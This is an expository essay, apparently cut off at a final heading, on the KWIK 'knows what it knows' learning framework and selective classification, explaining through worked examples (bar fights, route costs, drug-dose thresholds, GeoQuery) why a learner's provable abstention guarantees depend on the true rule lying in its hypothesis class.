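# Realizability and why provable ignorance is relative to a hypothesis class

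## What does it mean for a learner to know that it does not know?

Machine learning is the study of programs that work out a rule from examples and apply it to new cases. Most of these programs answer every question they get, but one branch of the theory studies programs that can output "I don't know" instead. Balsubramani (2015), in *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification*, compares the choice to that of a general practitioner with an unusual patient, who can risk a wrong diagnosis or refer the patient to a specialist, which takes more time and money. Researchers have proved that some of these programs give only right answers and output "I don't know" only a limited number of times.

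The proofs assume realizability, which means that the true rule is among the candidate rules the program considers from the start. The program's designers supply these candidates, and the program uses them to judge what it doesn't know. It answers a case only if all the candidates that still fit the evidence agree on it, and otherwise declines. Its ignorance is therefore relative to the set of candidates, and the proofs guarantee little if the true rule is not in that set.

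The idea of declining to answer goes back at least to C. K. Chow's papers of 1957 and 1970 on classifiers with a "reject" option, and several practical methods now build on it. According to *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025), a model that detects its own ignorance can withhold an answer, pass the case to another model or a human expert, or report its uncertainty to the user.

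### The basic terms

A small example from *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) introduces the terms. A bar has four patrons, A, B, C and D, and its owner wants to predict on which nights a fight will break out. One patron, the instigator, starts a fight whenever present, unless another patron, the peacemaker, is also there. The owner does not know which patron is the instigator and which is the peacemaker.

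- An input is the case that calls for an answer: here, the group of patrons in the bar tonight.
- A label is the correct answer for an input: "fight" or "no fight".
- The hypothesis class, written H, is the set of possible rules that the learner considers. Each rule here names one instigator and one peacemaker, so four patrons give 4 × 3 = 12 rules.
- The target function, written h\*, is the rule that really produces the labels. Say that C is the instigator and D the peacemaker.
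- The version space is the set of hypotheses in H that agree with all the labels seen so far. Suppose A, B and C come in without D, and a fight breaks out. The peacemaker must have been absent, so it is D, and the instigator could be any of the other three. Nine rules drop out and three remain.
- The agreement region is the set of inputs on which every hypothesis in the version space gives the same output. Any group that includes D now belongs to it, since all three remaining rules give "no fight".
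- Abstention, written ⊥, is the output "I don't know", given in place of a prediction. If A and B come in alone, two of the remaining rules give "fight" and one gives "no fight", so a careful learner outputs ⊥.

A majority vote would have gone wrong on that last night, because the instigator is C, who stayed at home, and this is why the learner must insist on unanimity. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) studies this policy, in which the learner predicts wherever all the consistent hypotheses agree and rejects everything else. The paper traces the term "version space", meaning the set of consistent hypotheses, to Tom Mitchell's work of 1977. It contrasts the policy with the usual practice, in which a classifier computes a score for its top answer and declines when the score falls below a threshold. That score comes from one fitted rule,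 whereas unanimity depends on all the rules that the data have not yet ruled out.

*Selective Prediction from Agreement* (Khosravani, 2026) applies the same policy to image classifiers. Its method starts from a handful of labeled images and a limit on how fast a classifier's scores may change from one image to a similar one. It labels a further image only if every classifier that fits those labels and stays within that limit would give the image the same label. Khosravani notes that this guarantees only agreement within the class, and that agreement implies correctness only under further conditions. In this field's theorems, a learner that "knows" an answer has checked only that the hypotheses in its class agree on it.

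### The KWIK protocol

Li and colleagues turned the policy into a general standard, which they named KWIK, for "knows what it knows". It takes the form of a game between a learner and an environment, meaning whatever supplies the questions. Both are given the hypothesis class H and two small numbers, ε and δ.

1. The environment picks a target function h\* from H and keeps it secret. It may pick the one that is worst for the learner.
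2. The environment picks an input x, again as unhelpfully as it likes.
3. The learner outputs a prediction ŷ or ⊥.
4. If the learner predicts, ŷ must lie within ε of the true value y = h\*(x). A single miss fails the entire run.
5. If the learner outputs ⊥, it sees the label, or a noisy observation of it. After a prediction it sees nothing.
6. The environment picks another input, and steps 2 to 5 repeat.

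A KWIK learner must have a probability of at most δ of failing on a run, and the number of times it abstains over a whole run must stay below a bound, B(ε, δ), which ideally grows no faster than a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the parameters that describe H. An algorithm can trivially meet the first condition alone by always outputting ⊥, or the second alone by always guessing.

The bar example has no noise, so the learner could set both ε and δ to zero, but they matter when observations involve chance. For example, a learner that has to state the probability that a biased coin lands heads can output ⊥ on the first T flips, record the results, and from then on predict the frequency it saw. Li and colleagues show that T = (1/(2ε²)) ln(2/δ) flips suffice. By this formula, 185 flips are enough to estimate the probability to within 0.1 with at most a 5% chance of failure.

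Step 2 lets an adversary choose the inputs because Li and colleagues had in mind agents that learn by trial and error, where the agent's own behavior determines what it observes. A theory that assumes inputs arrive at random from a fixed source does not fit an agent that keeps walking down the same corridor. A guarantee that holds for every sequence of inputs covers the agent whatever it does.

That strength makes some problems impractical under KWIK even though they are easy in the older mistake-bound model. In the older model, the learner must answer every time, and only the number of wrong answers is limited. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, give the example of a lock with a single correct combination of n binary digits. A learner that may err can predict "wrong combination" for every new combination and make only one mistake. A KWIK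 learner cannot do this, because any untried combination might be the right one. In the worst case it outputs ⊥ on 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, which is more than a million for twenty digits.

### A worked example: finding the cheapest route

A navigation problem from the same 2008 paper best illustrates what KWIK adds. An agent travels repeatedly from a start to a goal by one of three routes. Each edge of the network has a list of three numbers that the agent can see. The cost of an edge is a weighted sum of its three numbers, with weights w = [1, 2, 0] that the agent does not know. For example, an edge marked [1, 1, 1] costs 1 + 2 + 0 = 3. The agent learns the cost of an edge by crossing it.

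| Route | Edges | True cost | Estimated cost with weights [1, 1, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | four of [1, 1, 1], two of [0, 0, 1] | 12 | 14 |
| Middle | four of [1, 1, 1], one of [1, 0, 0] | 13 | 13 |
| Bottom | four of [1, 1, 1], one of [0, 1, 1], one of [0, 0, 0] | 14 | 14 |

(Li and colleagues at first list the bottom route at 15, but their own working gives 14.)

Knowing nothing about costs, the agent begins with the middle route, which has the fewest edges. It finds that [1, 1, 1] edges cost 3 and [1, 0, 0] edges cost 1. An ordinary learner looks for one set of weights that fits the data, and the weights [1, 1, 1] fit perfectly. Under these weights, the top and bottom routes would cost 14 and the middle route 13, so the agent takes the middle route again and sees the same two costs. It will repeat this forever and never find the route that costs 12, because nothing it observes on the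 middle route contradicts its estimate.

A KWIK learner determines which weights fit the two observations. The cost of [1, 0, 0] fixes the first weight at 1. The cost of [1, 1, 1] then forces the second and third weights to add up to 2, but doesn't determine either one. The version space therefore contains every set of weights of the form [1, 2 − t, t].

The edge [0, 1, 1] costs (2 − t) + t = 2, whatever t is. The agent has never crossed that edge, but it can work out the cost from what it has seen, because [0, 1, 1] is [1, 1, 1] minus [1, 0, 0], which gives 3 − 1. The bottom route must therefore cost 14, so the agent can rule it out without trying it. The agent can't work out the cost of the edge [0, 0, 1], which is t, because no sum or difference of the observed lists produces [0, 0, 1]. The top route costs 12 + 2t, so it costs less than the middle route does only if t is below one half.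 The ordinary learner had in effect picked t = 1 without evidence.

So the learner outputs ⊥ for [0, 0, 1]. Li and colleagues then have the agent provisionally assume that an unknown edge costs 0, which gives it a reason to try that edge. On its second trip, the agent takes the top route and finds that the edge does cost 0. That fixes t at 0 and the weights at [1, 2, 0], and from then on the agent takes the cheapest route. In a larger network with d weights, every trip either follows the cheapest route or reveals a list that is not a linear combination of earlier ones. The second kind of trip can happen at most d times, so the agent fails to take the cheapest route at most d times.

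### Realizability, misspecification and the agnostic setting

The agent inferred the cost of [0, 1, 1] for every possible choice of weights, but it assumed without testing that cost is a weighted sum of those three numbers. Li and colleagues state this assumption when they call their setting "realizable", meaning "we assume the target function is in the hypothesis class", or h\* ∈ H.

A class is misspecified when that assumption fails and every hypothesis in the class is false. In the network, some edges might carry a toll that the three numbers do not record. In the bar, there might be two instigators. A false hypothesis can still be right about most inputs, so a misspecified class may serve well for years, but its predictions are no longer guaranteed to be accurate. In their KWIK definition, Li and colleagues require the bound on abstentions to hold even when the target lies outside H,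 though the predictions need not then be accurate. A learner that meets the definition must therefore stop saying "I don't know" once it reaches the bound, even if H does not contain the target.

Later authors have mostly kept the realizability assumption and stated it as a condition. In *Reliable learning in challenging environments*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) describe a learner that attaches a certificate to some of its predictions. A certified prediction is correct unless someone has tampered with the input beyond a stated amount or the true target function lies outside the hypothesis class. In *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, Edelman and Goel (2026) let an adversary insert inputs of its choice into an otherwise random stream, but every label still comes from a target inside the class. They note that realizability ensures that the version space never becomes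 empty.

Realizability might hold for a bar with four regulars, but it looks very unlikely for an agent whose hypotheses are models of its whole environment. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a 2016 talk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, presents KWIK as a way for a classifier to check with a human when its training data leave a case open. According to the talk, realizability is one of the method's main problems, because the real universe will not be in the hypothesis class when "your hypotheses need to fit in your head".

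A standard way to drop this assumption in learning theory is the agnostic setting, where a learner may use a hypothesis class as a guide but nobody assumes that the class contains the truth. The learner is usually compared with the best hypothesis in the class. In *Quantum Learning Theory Beyond Batch Binary Classification* (2023), the quantity to keep small is the learner's error rate minus the lowest error rate of any hypothesis in H. If the best of the bar owner's twelve rules is wrong on 10% of nights, a learner that is wrong on 11% is within one percentage point of the best rule. This standard concerns the average error rate and doesn't tell the owner which nights the learner will get wrong, whereas KWIK's guarantee covers each individual answer.

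### Known and unknown unknowns

For this kind of learner, a known unknown is a question on which the hypotheses in its version space disagree. The cost of [0, 0, 1] was one, and so was the night when A and B came in alone. In both cases the learner already has the rival answers, and the true label would eliminate some of them. The MIRI talk describes this kind of ambiguity as not knowing which model is correct. It is commonly called epistemic uncertainty, and it differs from the chance in a coin flip, which remains even when the learner knows the coin's bias exactly.

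An unknown unknown is a possibility that no hypothesis in the class represents. Suppose that A starts a fight whenever present and nobody keeps the peace. None of the twelve rules describes this bar, since each of them names a peacemaker. As before, A, B and C come in on the first night, a fight breaks out, and the learner infers that the absent D must be the peacemaker. Then A and D come in together. All three remaining rules give "no fight", so the learner predicts no fight, but one breaks out. The learner had no reason, by its own criterion, to treat that night as doubtful, because it reasoned just as it had in the original bar, where the same inference about D was sound.

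Donald Rumsfeld, then US defense secretary, made the phrase "unknown unknowns" famous at a press briefing in February 2002, and machine-learning researchers have since used it in a narrower sense. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016) uses "known unknowns" for cases a model gets wrong with low confidence and "unknown unknowns" for those it gets wrong with high confidence. That usage classifies errors, whereas the definition above concerns what the hypothesis class leaves out. A confident error, as the term is used here, is a wrong prediction made where the learner meets its own criterion for knowing the answer.

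Omitting the true hypothesis from the class does not always cause a confident error, because the surviving hypotheses may be right about the inputs that actually arrive. Confident errors can also occur when the class contains the truth. In the navigation problem, the ordinary learner predicted 14 for the top route instead of the correct 12, even though the true weights were in its class, because it ignored other weights that fit the data equally well. Requiring all surviving hypotheses to agree before making a prediction prevents that error, but it does not help the owner of the bar without a peacemaker, whose class omits the true hypothesis.

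## Why does the guarantee need the truth to be in the class?

The bar owner whose list omitted the true rule reasoned as carefully as the owner whose list contained it. The simplest KWIK algorithm shows where the omission breaks the guarantee, because its correctness proof takes only a few lines and uses realizability exactly once.

### The enumeration algorithm

Li and colleagues call it the enumeration algorithm. It applies to any finite hypothesis class H, provided that the labels contain no noise. The algorithm stores the version space, V, as an explicit list, which at the start is the whole of H. It then treats every input x in the same way:

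1. Compute the output h(x) of each hypothesis h in V.
2. If all the outputs are the same, predict that output. No label comes back, and V stays as it is.
3. If at least two outputs differ, output ⊥ and receive the label y. Delete from V every hypothesis whose output on x was not y.

With the bar's 12 rules, the enumeration algorithm outputs ⊥ on at most 11 nights, however long the bar stays open. The number is often smaller because one label can rule out many rules at once, as the first fight ruled out nine. Li and colleagues compare this with memorization, in which the learner outputs ⊥ the first time it meets each group of patrons and afterwards repeats the result it recorded. Four patrons can form 16 groups, counting the empty bar, so memorization's limit of 16 is close to enumeration's 11. With 20 patrons, enumeration outputs ⊥ at most 379 times, whereas memorization may do so more than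 a million times. Enumeration abstains less because it predicts results for groups the owner has never seen, and only the hypothesis class justifies those predictions.

Balsubramani points out that a long list of hypotheses can take up far too much memory. For some classes, a program can check for agreement without a list. In the navigation problem, the program only had to test whether a new edge was a combination of edges the agent had already crossed.

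### The one step that uses realizability

The guarantee has two halves, a limit on abstentions and a promise of accuracy, and each has its own proof.

The algorithm can abstain at most |H| − 1 times. It outputs ⊥ only when two hypotheses in V give different outputs. The label can match at most one of those outputs, so every abstention deletes at least one hypothesis. Before the k-th abstention, earlier ones have deleted at least k − 1 hypotheses, leaving at most |H| − (k − 1). A disagreement requires at least two hypotheses, so |H| − (k − 1) ≥ 2, which gives k ≤ |H| − 1.

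The proof of accuracy follows the target function h\* through the run:

1. At the start V equals H, and H contains h\*.
2. Every label is y = h\*(x), so h\* never contradicts a label and the algorithm never deletes it.
3. V therefore always contains h\*. If everything in V gives the same output on x, that output is h\*(x), which is the right answer.

Realizability enters only in the first line, in the words "H contains h\*". When all the remaining hypotheses agree on an input, their shared prediction must be correct because the true hypothesis, h\*, is among them. If h\* was never in H, their agreement doesn't guarantee that the prediction is correct.

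The counting proof requires only that each label is a single value. It doesn't use h\*, so the limit of |H| − 1 holds even if the labels come from a function outside H. Li and colleagues could therefore keep the limit under misspecification, but not the guarantee of accuracy.

Such a learner's abstention rate falls toward zero whether or not its class contains the truth. An outside observer could therefore mistake the falling rate for successful learning even when the class excludes the truth.

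The second line of the accuracy proof has its own condition, that every label is correct, so the enumeration algorithm requires noise-free labels. Suppose H contains h\*, but someone records a fight on a night when there was none. If the learner was in doubt about that night, the false label makes it delete h\*, and from then on it is in the same position as a learner whose class never contained the truth.

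### The same step in other guarantees

The reasoning is at least twenty years older than KWIK. Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, studied learners that produce a program with three possible outputs: "yes", "no" and "I don't know". They call a learning algorithm reliable if its program outputs "yes" or "no" only when that answer is correct. For the program to be useful as well, it must, with probability at least 1 − δ, output "I don't know" on at most a fraction ε of the inputs drawn from nature.

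One example is the American tax rule for who counts as a dependent, which combines facts about age, income, schooling and family. The full rule is hard to learn all at once, so a teacher breaks it into small pieces, such as "my child or my parent" and, later, "income below 1,900 dollars, and my child or my parent". Each piece joins only two items with "and" or "or", and each item is either a plain fact or a piece already taught. For every piece, the learner keeps all the candidate formulas that fit the examples and uses the piece's value only when they all agree. The finished program can then answer "I don't know" about an underage great-great-great-granddaughter whose intervening relatives have all died, where an ordinary program might misclassify her.

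Rivest and Sloan rely on agreement among the candidates because the true formula is known to be one of them. This is reasonable in their setting, because a cooperative teacher has cut the rule into pieces of the right shape. If the teacher skipped a step, so that one piece needed three items at once, the candidates would all be false but might still agree on many inputs. The learner treats an agreed value as a fact when it learns the next piece, so an error could spread to everything built on it.

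The paper ends by describing keeping all the candidates as the philosophically correct approach to induction in general, because "one can never be completely certain that one has learned correctly". That is a good reason not to settle on one candidate too early. But the same doubt applies to the list of candidates, and the method has no protection if the true formula was never on it.

El-Yaniv and Wiener put the idea into the standard statistical setting in 2010. Their learner receives m labeled examples drawn at random from a fixed source, then gets new inputs from the same source and sees no more labels. Its coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and its risk is its error rate on those answers. The learner computes the version space from the m examples and answers only in the agreement region, so its risk is exactly zero, by the same three-line proof. This is perfect selective classification,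 and Balsubramani describes the strategy as essentially the enumeration algorithm run in one batch.

The harder part was to show that such a learner answers often enough to be worth having. For a finite class, El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

coverage ≥ 1 − (1/m) × (min(|H|, |X|) × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)),

where |X| is the number of possible inputs. The bar has 12 rules and 16 possible groups. By this formula, if the groups come in at random, 114 recorded nights are enough to be 95% sure that the learner will answer on at least 90% of future nights.

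They also prove that, given the class and the data, the agreement region is the largest set of inputs that any strategy can answer with guaranteed zero risk. Suppose a rival strategy answers an input on which two surviving hypotheses disagree. At least one of them contradicts the rival's answer. That hypothesis fits all the data, so it could be the truth, in which case the rival has made an error. But the proof assumes that the truth belongs to the class. A function outside H can fit all the data and still contradict the unanimous answer, so if such a function could be the truth, answers in the agreement region could be wrong too.

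Realizability guarantees accuracy, but it doesn't always guarantee useful coverage, which can fall to zero when the class is infinite. El-Yaniv and Wiener place the inputs on two curved arcs that bulge toward each other, and let H be the straight lines that could separate the arcs. After any finite number of examples, some line that fits them all can still cut off a sliver of arc between two neighboring examples. The learner must then abstain on practically every new input, even though the true line is in its class. El-Yaniv and Wiener do guarantee substantial coverage for inputs that form bell-shaped clusters.

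### Unanimous and wrong

A threshold classifies a number x as 1 if x is at least some value t, and as 0 otherwise. Let H be the class of all thresholds. Suppose x is the dose of a drug, 1 means "this dose helps the patient", and the drug helps only at doses from 8 to 9.5, because less has no effect and more does harm. No threshold describes this drug, since any threshold that gives 1 at a dose of 8 also gives 1 at every higher dose.

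The learner receives the doses 1, 2, 9 and 8, in that order. Each time, the thresholds in its version space disagree, so it outputs ⊥ and receives the label. The labels are 0 for doses 1 and 2, and 1 for doses 9 and 8. The zeros rule out every threshold up to and including 2, and the ones rule out every threshold above 8, which leaves all values of t with 2 < t ≤ 8.

The next dose is 10. Since 10 is larger than every surviving t, every surviving threshold gives 1, so the learner predicts that a dose of 10 helps, when in fact it does harm. The learner makes this confident error even though all four labels were correct and it followed its rules exactly, without choosing one surviving hypothesis over another.

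The infinitely many thresholds in that vote all agree about dose 10 because a threshold's output never changes back once it has changed to 1. The designer introduced this property by choosing the class, and no observation supports it for doses above 9.

### Why feedback never corrects the error

Under the KWIK rules, the learner sees a label only after it outputs ⊥ ("I don't know"). It made a prediction at dose 10, so it never sees that patient's outcome. The table shows what it does with further doses.

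| Dose | Surviving thresholds give | Learner's output | Truth | Label returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | all 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| 5 | some 0, some 1 | ⊥ | 0 | 0 |
| 8.5 | all 1 | 1 | 1 | none |
| 10 | all 1 | 1 | 0 | none |
| 12 | all 1 | 1 | 0 | none |

New labels arrive only for doses between 2 and 8. The truth is 0 there, so each label deletes some of the lower thresholds. For example, the label for dose 5 leaves only the thresholds above 5 and up to 8. None of these labels can delete the threshold at 8, because it agrees with the truth on every dose up to 9.5. The version space therefore shrinks toward that single false hypothesis but never becomes empty. An empty version space would have shown that the class was wrong.

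If H contains only whole-number thresholds, six of them are consistent with the first four labels: 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. The learner can then abstain at most five more times. Once only the threshold at 8 is left, the learner answers for every dose and is wrong about every dose above 9.5, so it can make any number of errors without exceeding its limit on abstentions.

A different order of doses would not have helped. To refute every threshold, the learner would need a label of 1 at some dose and a label of 0 at a higher one, but getting either label removes its reason to ask for the other. If it gets a 1 at dose 9 first, every remaining threshold gives 1 at dose 10, so the learner answers there and gets no label. If it meets dose 10 first, while still in doubt, it receives a 0 and keeps only thresholds above 10. Every remaining threshold then gives 0 at dose 9, so the learner declares a helpful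 dose useless and again gets no label.

The same problem arises whenever there are only two possible labels. The algorithm receives a label only when some of the remaining hypotheses predict 0 and others predict 1, so whichever label it receives, some hypotheses survive. A KWIK learner that predicts "fight" or "no fight" can therefore never empty its version space by enumeration, whatever the truth is. A label can contradict every remaining hypothesis at once only if there are three or more possible labels.

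KWIK withholds the label after the learner makes a prediction. When the class contains the truth, the learner loses nothing, because every surviving hypothesis already gives the correct label in the agreement region and seeing it would eliminate none of them. Balsubramani notes that a protocol that reveals every label is still consistent with the original KWIK framework, because the enumeration algorithm makes no mistakes. When the class omits the truth, the withheld labels are the ones that could reveal an error shared by all the surviving hypotheses. In the older mistake-bound model, the learner would have seen the correct label for dose 10 right after its wrong prediction, and that label would have contradicted every surviving threshold.

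Some learners skip these labels on purpose to save money. In active learning, the learner chooses which labels to request. An algorithm that Cohn, Atlas and Ladner published in 1994 requests labels only for inputs outside the agreement region. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2012), in *Active Learning via Perfect Selective Classification*, showed how to turn a perfect selective classifier into an active learner. For linear classifiers and inputs in bell-shaped clusters, they proved an exponential saving in labels. Their results cover only the realizable case. Outside it, a learner that requests labels only where its hypotheses disagree never requests the labels that would reveal an error they all share.

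The threshold learner does no harm if nobody ever prescribes more than 9.5. Up to that dose, the truth coincides with the threshold at 8, and the accuracy proof works with that threshold in place of h\*. The threshold starts on the list, no label deletes it, and every unanimous vote includes it. So the guarantee needs only one hypothesis in H that is right about all the inputs the learner will meet. This condition is weaker than realizability, and in practice a class that lacks the truth may well satisfy it. But nobody can check it in advance, because it concerns inputs that have not arrived yet. KWIK also lets the environment pick inputs adversarially, so it can pick a dose of 10, where the threshold at 8 is wrong.

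### A test on questions about US geography

Khani, Rinard and Liang (2016), in *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings*, tested what they call the unanimity principle on real data, where the hypothesis class almost certainly doesn't contain the truth. They applied it to a system that translates English questions into database queries. Their opening example is a user who asks how many painkillers to take. For that user, "don't know" is a much better reply than a wrong number.

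The model treats a question as a collection of words and a query as a collection of symbols called predicates. A mapping assigns each word a fixed set of predicates, possibly none, and the output for a question is the sum of the outputs for its words. The training examples pair whole questions with whole queries and don't show which word produced which predicate. The learner answers a new question only if all the mappings that reproduce every training example give the same output for it.

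The paper's first proposition is that every such answer equals the output of the true mapping, so precision, the share of answers that are right, is 100%. Like the enumeration proof, this result assumes that the family of mappings contains the true one. Khani and colleagues state this assumption when they claim the guarantee "provided our model family is well-specified".

Unanimity here often comes from adding and subtracting examples, as in the navigation problem. Subtracting "cities in Iowa" from "cities in Ohio" and adding "area of Iowa" leaves the words "area of Ohio". The same arithmetic on the three queries gives the query for the new question, whichever mapping is true. Khani and colleagues proved that the program can compare two mappings, suitably chosen at random, instead of checking infinitely many. If the consistent mappings disagree about a question, those two will give different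 outputs with probability 1.

They first generated an artificial true mapping from 50 words to 20 predicates, in which each word produced up to two predicates, and drew 120 training examples and 50 test examples from it. They compared unanimity with an ordinary method that fits one mapping by least squares and abstains when its output is too far from a whole number. To simulate an adversary, they drew hundreds of random subsets of the training data and picked those that most favored one method over the other. Unanimity kept 100% precision every time, and the adversary could reduce only the number of questions it answered. The single fitted mapping could fall below 100% precision whatever threshold they set for abstaining.

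They also let an adversary make up to a known number of changes to the training queries. The learner then kept every mapping that fitted the data to within that number of changes. Precision stayed at 100%, and the learner abstained more as the number grew. This fixes the problem of the single false label, but it adds the assumption that the stated number is large enough. In all these experiments the true mapping belonged to the class because the researchers had put it there. The results therefore confirm that the method works as the proposition states and that the ordinary method doesn't, but they can't show what happens when the true mapping is outside the class.

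For a test on real data, Khani and colleagues used GeoQuery, a standard collection of 880 questions about US geography, such as which river runs through the most states. They trained the system on 600 questions and tested it on the other 280. It found the right set of predicates for 70% of the test questions. For 84% of those, it could combine the predicates into a complete query in exactly one way, so it produced full queries for 59% of the test questions. Its precision, the share of its answers that were right, was 100% at every training set size they tried. The best system of the time reached 91.1% on both precision and recall, the share of all questions it got right, but had no guarantee against errors.

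The paper acknowledges that its "modeling assumptions are incorrect for real data". The predicates that an English word contributes can depend on its context. In GeoQuery, for example, "largest" means "longest" when it describes a river and "biggest" when it describes a city. Suppose a learner that works with single words sees the queries for "largest city", "city" and "river". Subtracting "city" from "largest city" and adding "river" gives "largest river", so every consistent mapping produces the predicate for "biggest" instead of "longest". The learner would find unanimous agreement on a wrong answer, as the threshold learner did at dose 10.

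Khani and colleagues knew about this problem and used pairs of neighboring words instead of single words, so that "largest river" and "largest city" became separate items. They also merged two predicates, added a marker at the end of each sentence, and removed the training examples that their best-fitting mapping could not reproduce. Finally, they let a word contribute a negative number of predicates. They had introduced negative numbers to give a geometric picture of unanimity, but these also fit the data better, because one GeoQuery predicate appears in every query unless the question contains a proper noun. With negative numbers, the end marker can add that predicate and each proper noun can remove it.

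These adjustments probably explain much of the success. People who knew the data reshaped the class until some hypothesis in it was right, or nearly right, about the questions in the collection. That is legitimate engineering, and it shows that unanimity can work very well even when the class doesn't contain the truth, if the class is wrong only about inputs that seldom occur. But it relied on people knowing where the class would fail, and nobody knows that for unfamiliar kinds of input. Removing the examples that didn't fit was also risky, because it treated every conflict between the data and the class as a fault in the data, when some may have been evidence against the class.

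The perfect score is also weaker evidence than it looks. The system answered about 196 of the 280 test questions at the level of predicates. A system with a 1.5% error rate would answer 196 questions without a mistake about one time in twenty. The test questions also came from the same collection as the training questions, whereas the proposition, when its assumption holds, covers any question, even one chosen by an adversary. Khani and colleagues suggest running a conventional system and using their method to certify 59% of its answers as correct. "Certify" is too strong for real English questions, since the proposition doesn't apply to them. The experiment supports an estimate that the error rate is low on questions like those in GeoQuery, which is the same kind of evidence we have for any well-tested classifier.

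## Would a larger hypothesis class solve the problem?

The threshold learner went wrong at dose 10 because its class contained only rules that never switch back from 1 to 0. If the designer had added every rule of the form "helps from dose a to dose b", some of them would have fitted the same four labels and given 0 at dose 10, so the learner would have abstained. A larger class can therefore replace a confident error with an abstention. But it also makes the learner abstain on cases it would have answered correctly, and if the class is large enough to rule out every confident error, the learner abstains on almost every case.

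### Why a larger class means fewer answers

Suppose two learners have seen the same labeled examples. One uses a class H₁, and the other uses H₂, which contains everything in H₁ and perhaps more. Their version spaces are V₁ and V₂.

1. Every hypothesis in V₁ fits the data and belongs to H₁. It therefore belongs to H₂ as well, so it is in V₂.
2. Take any input x on which all of V₂ agree. The hypotheses in V₁ are all in V₂, so they give that same output on x.
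3. Every input in the agreement region of V₂ is therefore in the agreement region of V₁.

On the same data, the agreement region of the larger class is therefore never larger than that of the smaller one. The proof requires V₁ to contain at least one hypothesis. If the data have refuted all of H₁, a learner using H₁ has no hypotheses left to predict with, while a learner using the larger class may still be able to answer.

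None of these steps uses realizability. If H₁ already contained the truth, the extra abstentions are unnecessary, since the learner would have answered correctly each time with the smaller class. If it did not, some of them replace confident errors. The learner cannot tell which case it is in.

Khani and colleagues enlarged their class to save computing time. At first, their mappings gave each word a non-negative whole number of each predicate, but checking whether all such mappings agree can be very slow. So they allowed fractions, and then negative numbers. Each change let in more mappings that fitted the examples, which shrank the set of questions the system could safely answer. Precision on the artificial data stayed at 100%, but with the larger classes the system needed somewhat more training examples to reach full coverage.

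### A line or a distance

Li and colleagues give an example in which the larger class helps. An unknown function has the value 2 at x = 2 and the value 4 at x = 8. If a learner considers only straight lines, exactly one fits, with slope (4 − 2)/(8 − 2) = 1/3 and equation y = x/3 + 4/3. At x = 1 the learner answers 5/3, and under the KWIK rules it gets no label because it answered.

Now let the class also contain the functions |x − c|, which give the distance from x to some unknown point c. The value at x = 2 means c is 0 or 4, and the value at x = 8 means c is 4 or 12, so c must be 4. At x = 1 this function gives 3 but the line gives 5/3, so the learner outputs ⊥ and receives the label 3. That eliminates the line, and from then on the learner correctly predicts |x − 4|.

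The larger class worked because the true function was in the part the designer added. If the true function had been the parabola through the same three points, the learner would have received the same labels and selected |x − 4| with the same certainty. It would then have output 0 at x = 4, where the parabola's value is 8/7. Adding parabolas to the class would fix this case, but the same error could then occur if the true function were a cubic.

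### The limit: allowing every function

Instead of adding families one by one, a designer could admit every function from inputs to labels. For any input the learner has not yet seen, some function fits all the past labels and gives 0 there, while another also fits them and gives 1. The learner must therefore abstain on every new input, and its agreement region is exactly the set of inputs whose labels it has already received.

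In the bar example, this class contains 2¹⁶ = 65,536 rules, one for each way of labeling the 16 possible groups. The learner becomes the memorization algorithm, which makes no errors because it predicts only for groups it has already seen. If there are infinitely many possible inputs, as with doses of a drug, it may keep abstaining forever.

Even this class rests on the assumption that the input determines the label. If the same group fights on nights with a football match but not on other nights, no function of the group alone can label every night correctly.

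A learner has to exclude some functions in advance to predict an unseen case. In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) calls it a basic lesson of machine learning, known as "no free lunch", that every learning algorithm needs restrictive assumptions, which help it in some circumstances and make it fail in others.

### What breadth costs

Most useful classes lie somewhere between a single family of rules and the class of all functions. Li and colleagues' union algorithm shows that some breadth is cheap. It combines k classes, each with its own KWIK learner, where learner i abstains at most Bᵢ times. The union algorithm outputs ⊥ if any of these learners does, or if two of them give different answers. The learners' own abstentions account for at most B₁ + … + Bₖ of the total. Each disagreement eliminates at least one learner, so there can be at most k − 1 disagreements. The bound is therefore

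(k − 1) + B₁ + … + Bₖ.

(Li and colleagues print the first term as 1 − k, but their proof gives k − 1.)

Lines and distance functions each have a bound of 2, so the union may abstain up to five times. In the example it abstained only three times, because both learners abstained on the same two inputs. Adding another class adds at most that class's own bound plus one. A union of a hundred classes with a bound of 10 each would abstain at most 1,099 times, which could be acceptable in many applications.

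But some ordinary families, even by themselves, can force a learner that must never be wrong to say "I don't know" very many times. One is the family of conjunctions, which are rules that give "yes" only when every condition on a list holds, such as "has a fever, has a rash and is not vaccinated". Suppose there are n yes-or-no facts about each case. A learner that may make mistakes can start with a list that requires each fact to be both true and false, and so answer "no" to everything. Its first mistake is on a case whose answer is "yes". That case contradicts n of the 2n conditions, so the learner drops them. It drops at least one more after each later mistake, so it makes at most n + 1 mistakes in all.

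A KWIK learner can't default to "no" in this way, and Li and colleagues state that it may need on the order of 2^(n/2) abstentions or more. With 40 facts, that is over a million, compared with 41 mistakes for the learner that guesses. The worst case is higher if conditions can be negated, as in "not vaccinated". A conjunction can then specify all n facts and be true of only one combination, so the class includes the combination lock, which takes up to 2^n − 1 abstentions. For 40 facts, that is more than a trillion.

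Permitting even one mistake can greatly reduce the number of abstentions. Balsubramani describes an algorithm by Sayedi and colleagues that makes at most k mistakes and abstains at most (k + 1) × |H|^(1/(k+1)) times. With a million hypotheses and one permitted mistake, the limit falls from 999,999 abstentions to 2,000. The algorithm predicts the majority label if at most 1,000 hypotheses disagree with it. Otherwise it abstains, and the true label then eliminates more than 1,000 hypotheses, so this can happen fewer than 1,000 times. If a majority prediction is wrong, at most 1,000 hypotheses survive, and ordinary enumeration can handle those. The algorithm must see the label after each prediction, and the proof still assumes that H contains the truth.

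### Classes meant to contain everything

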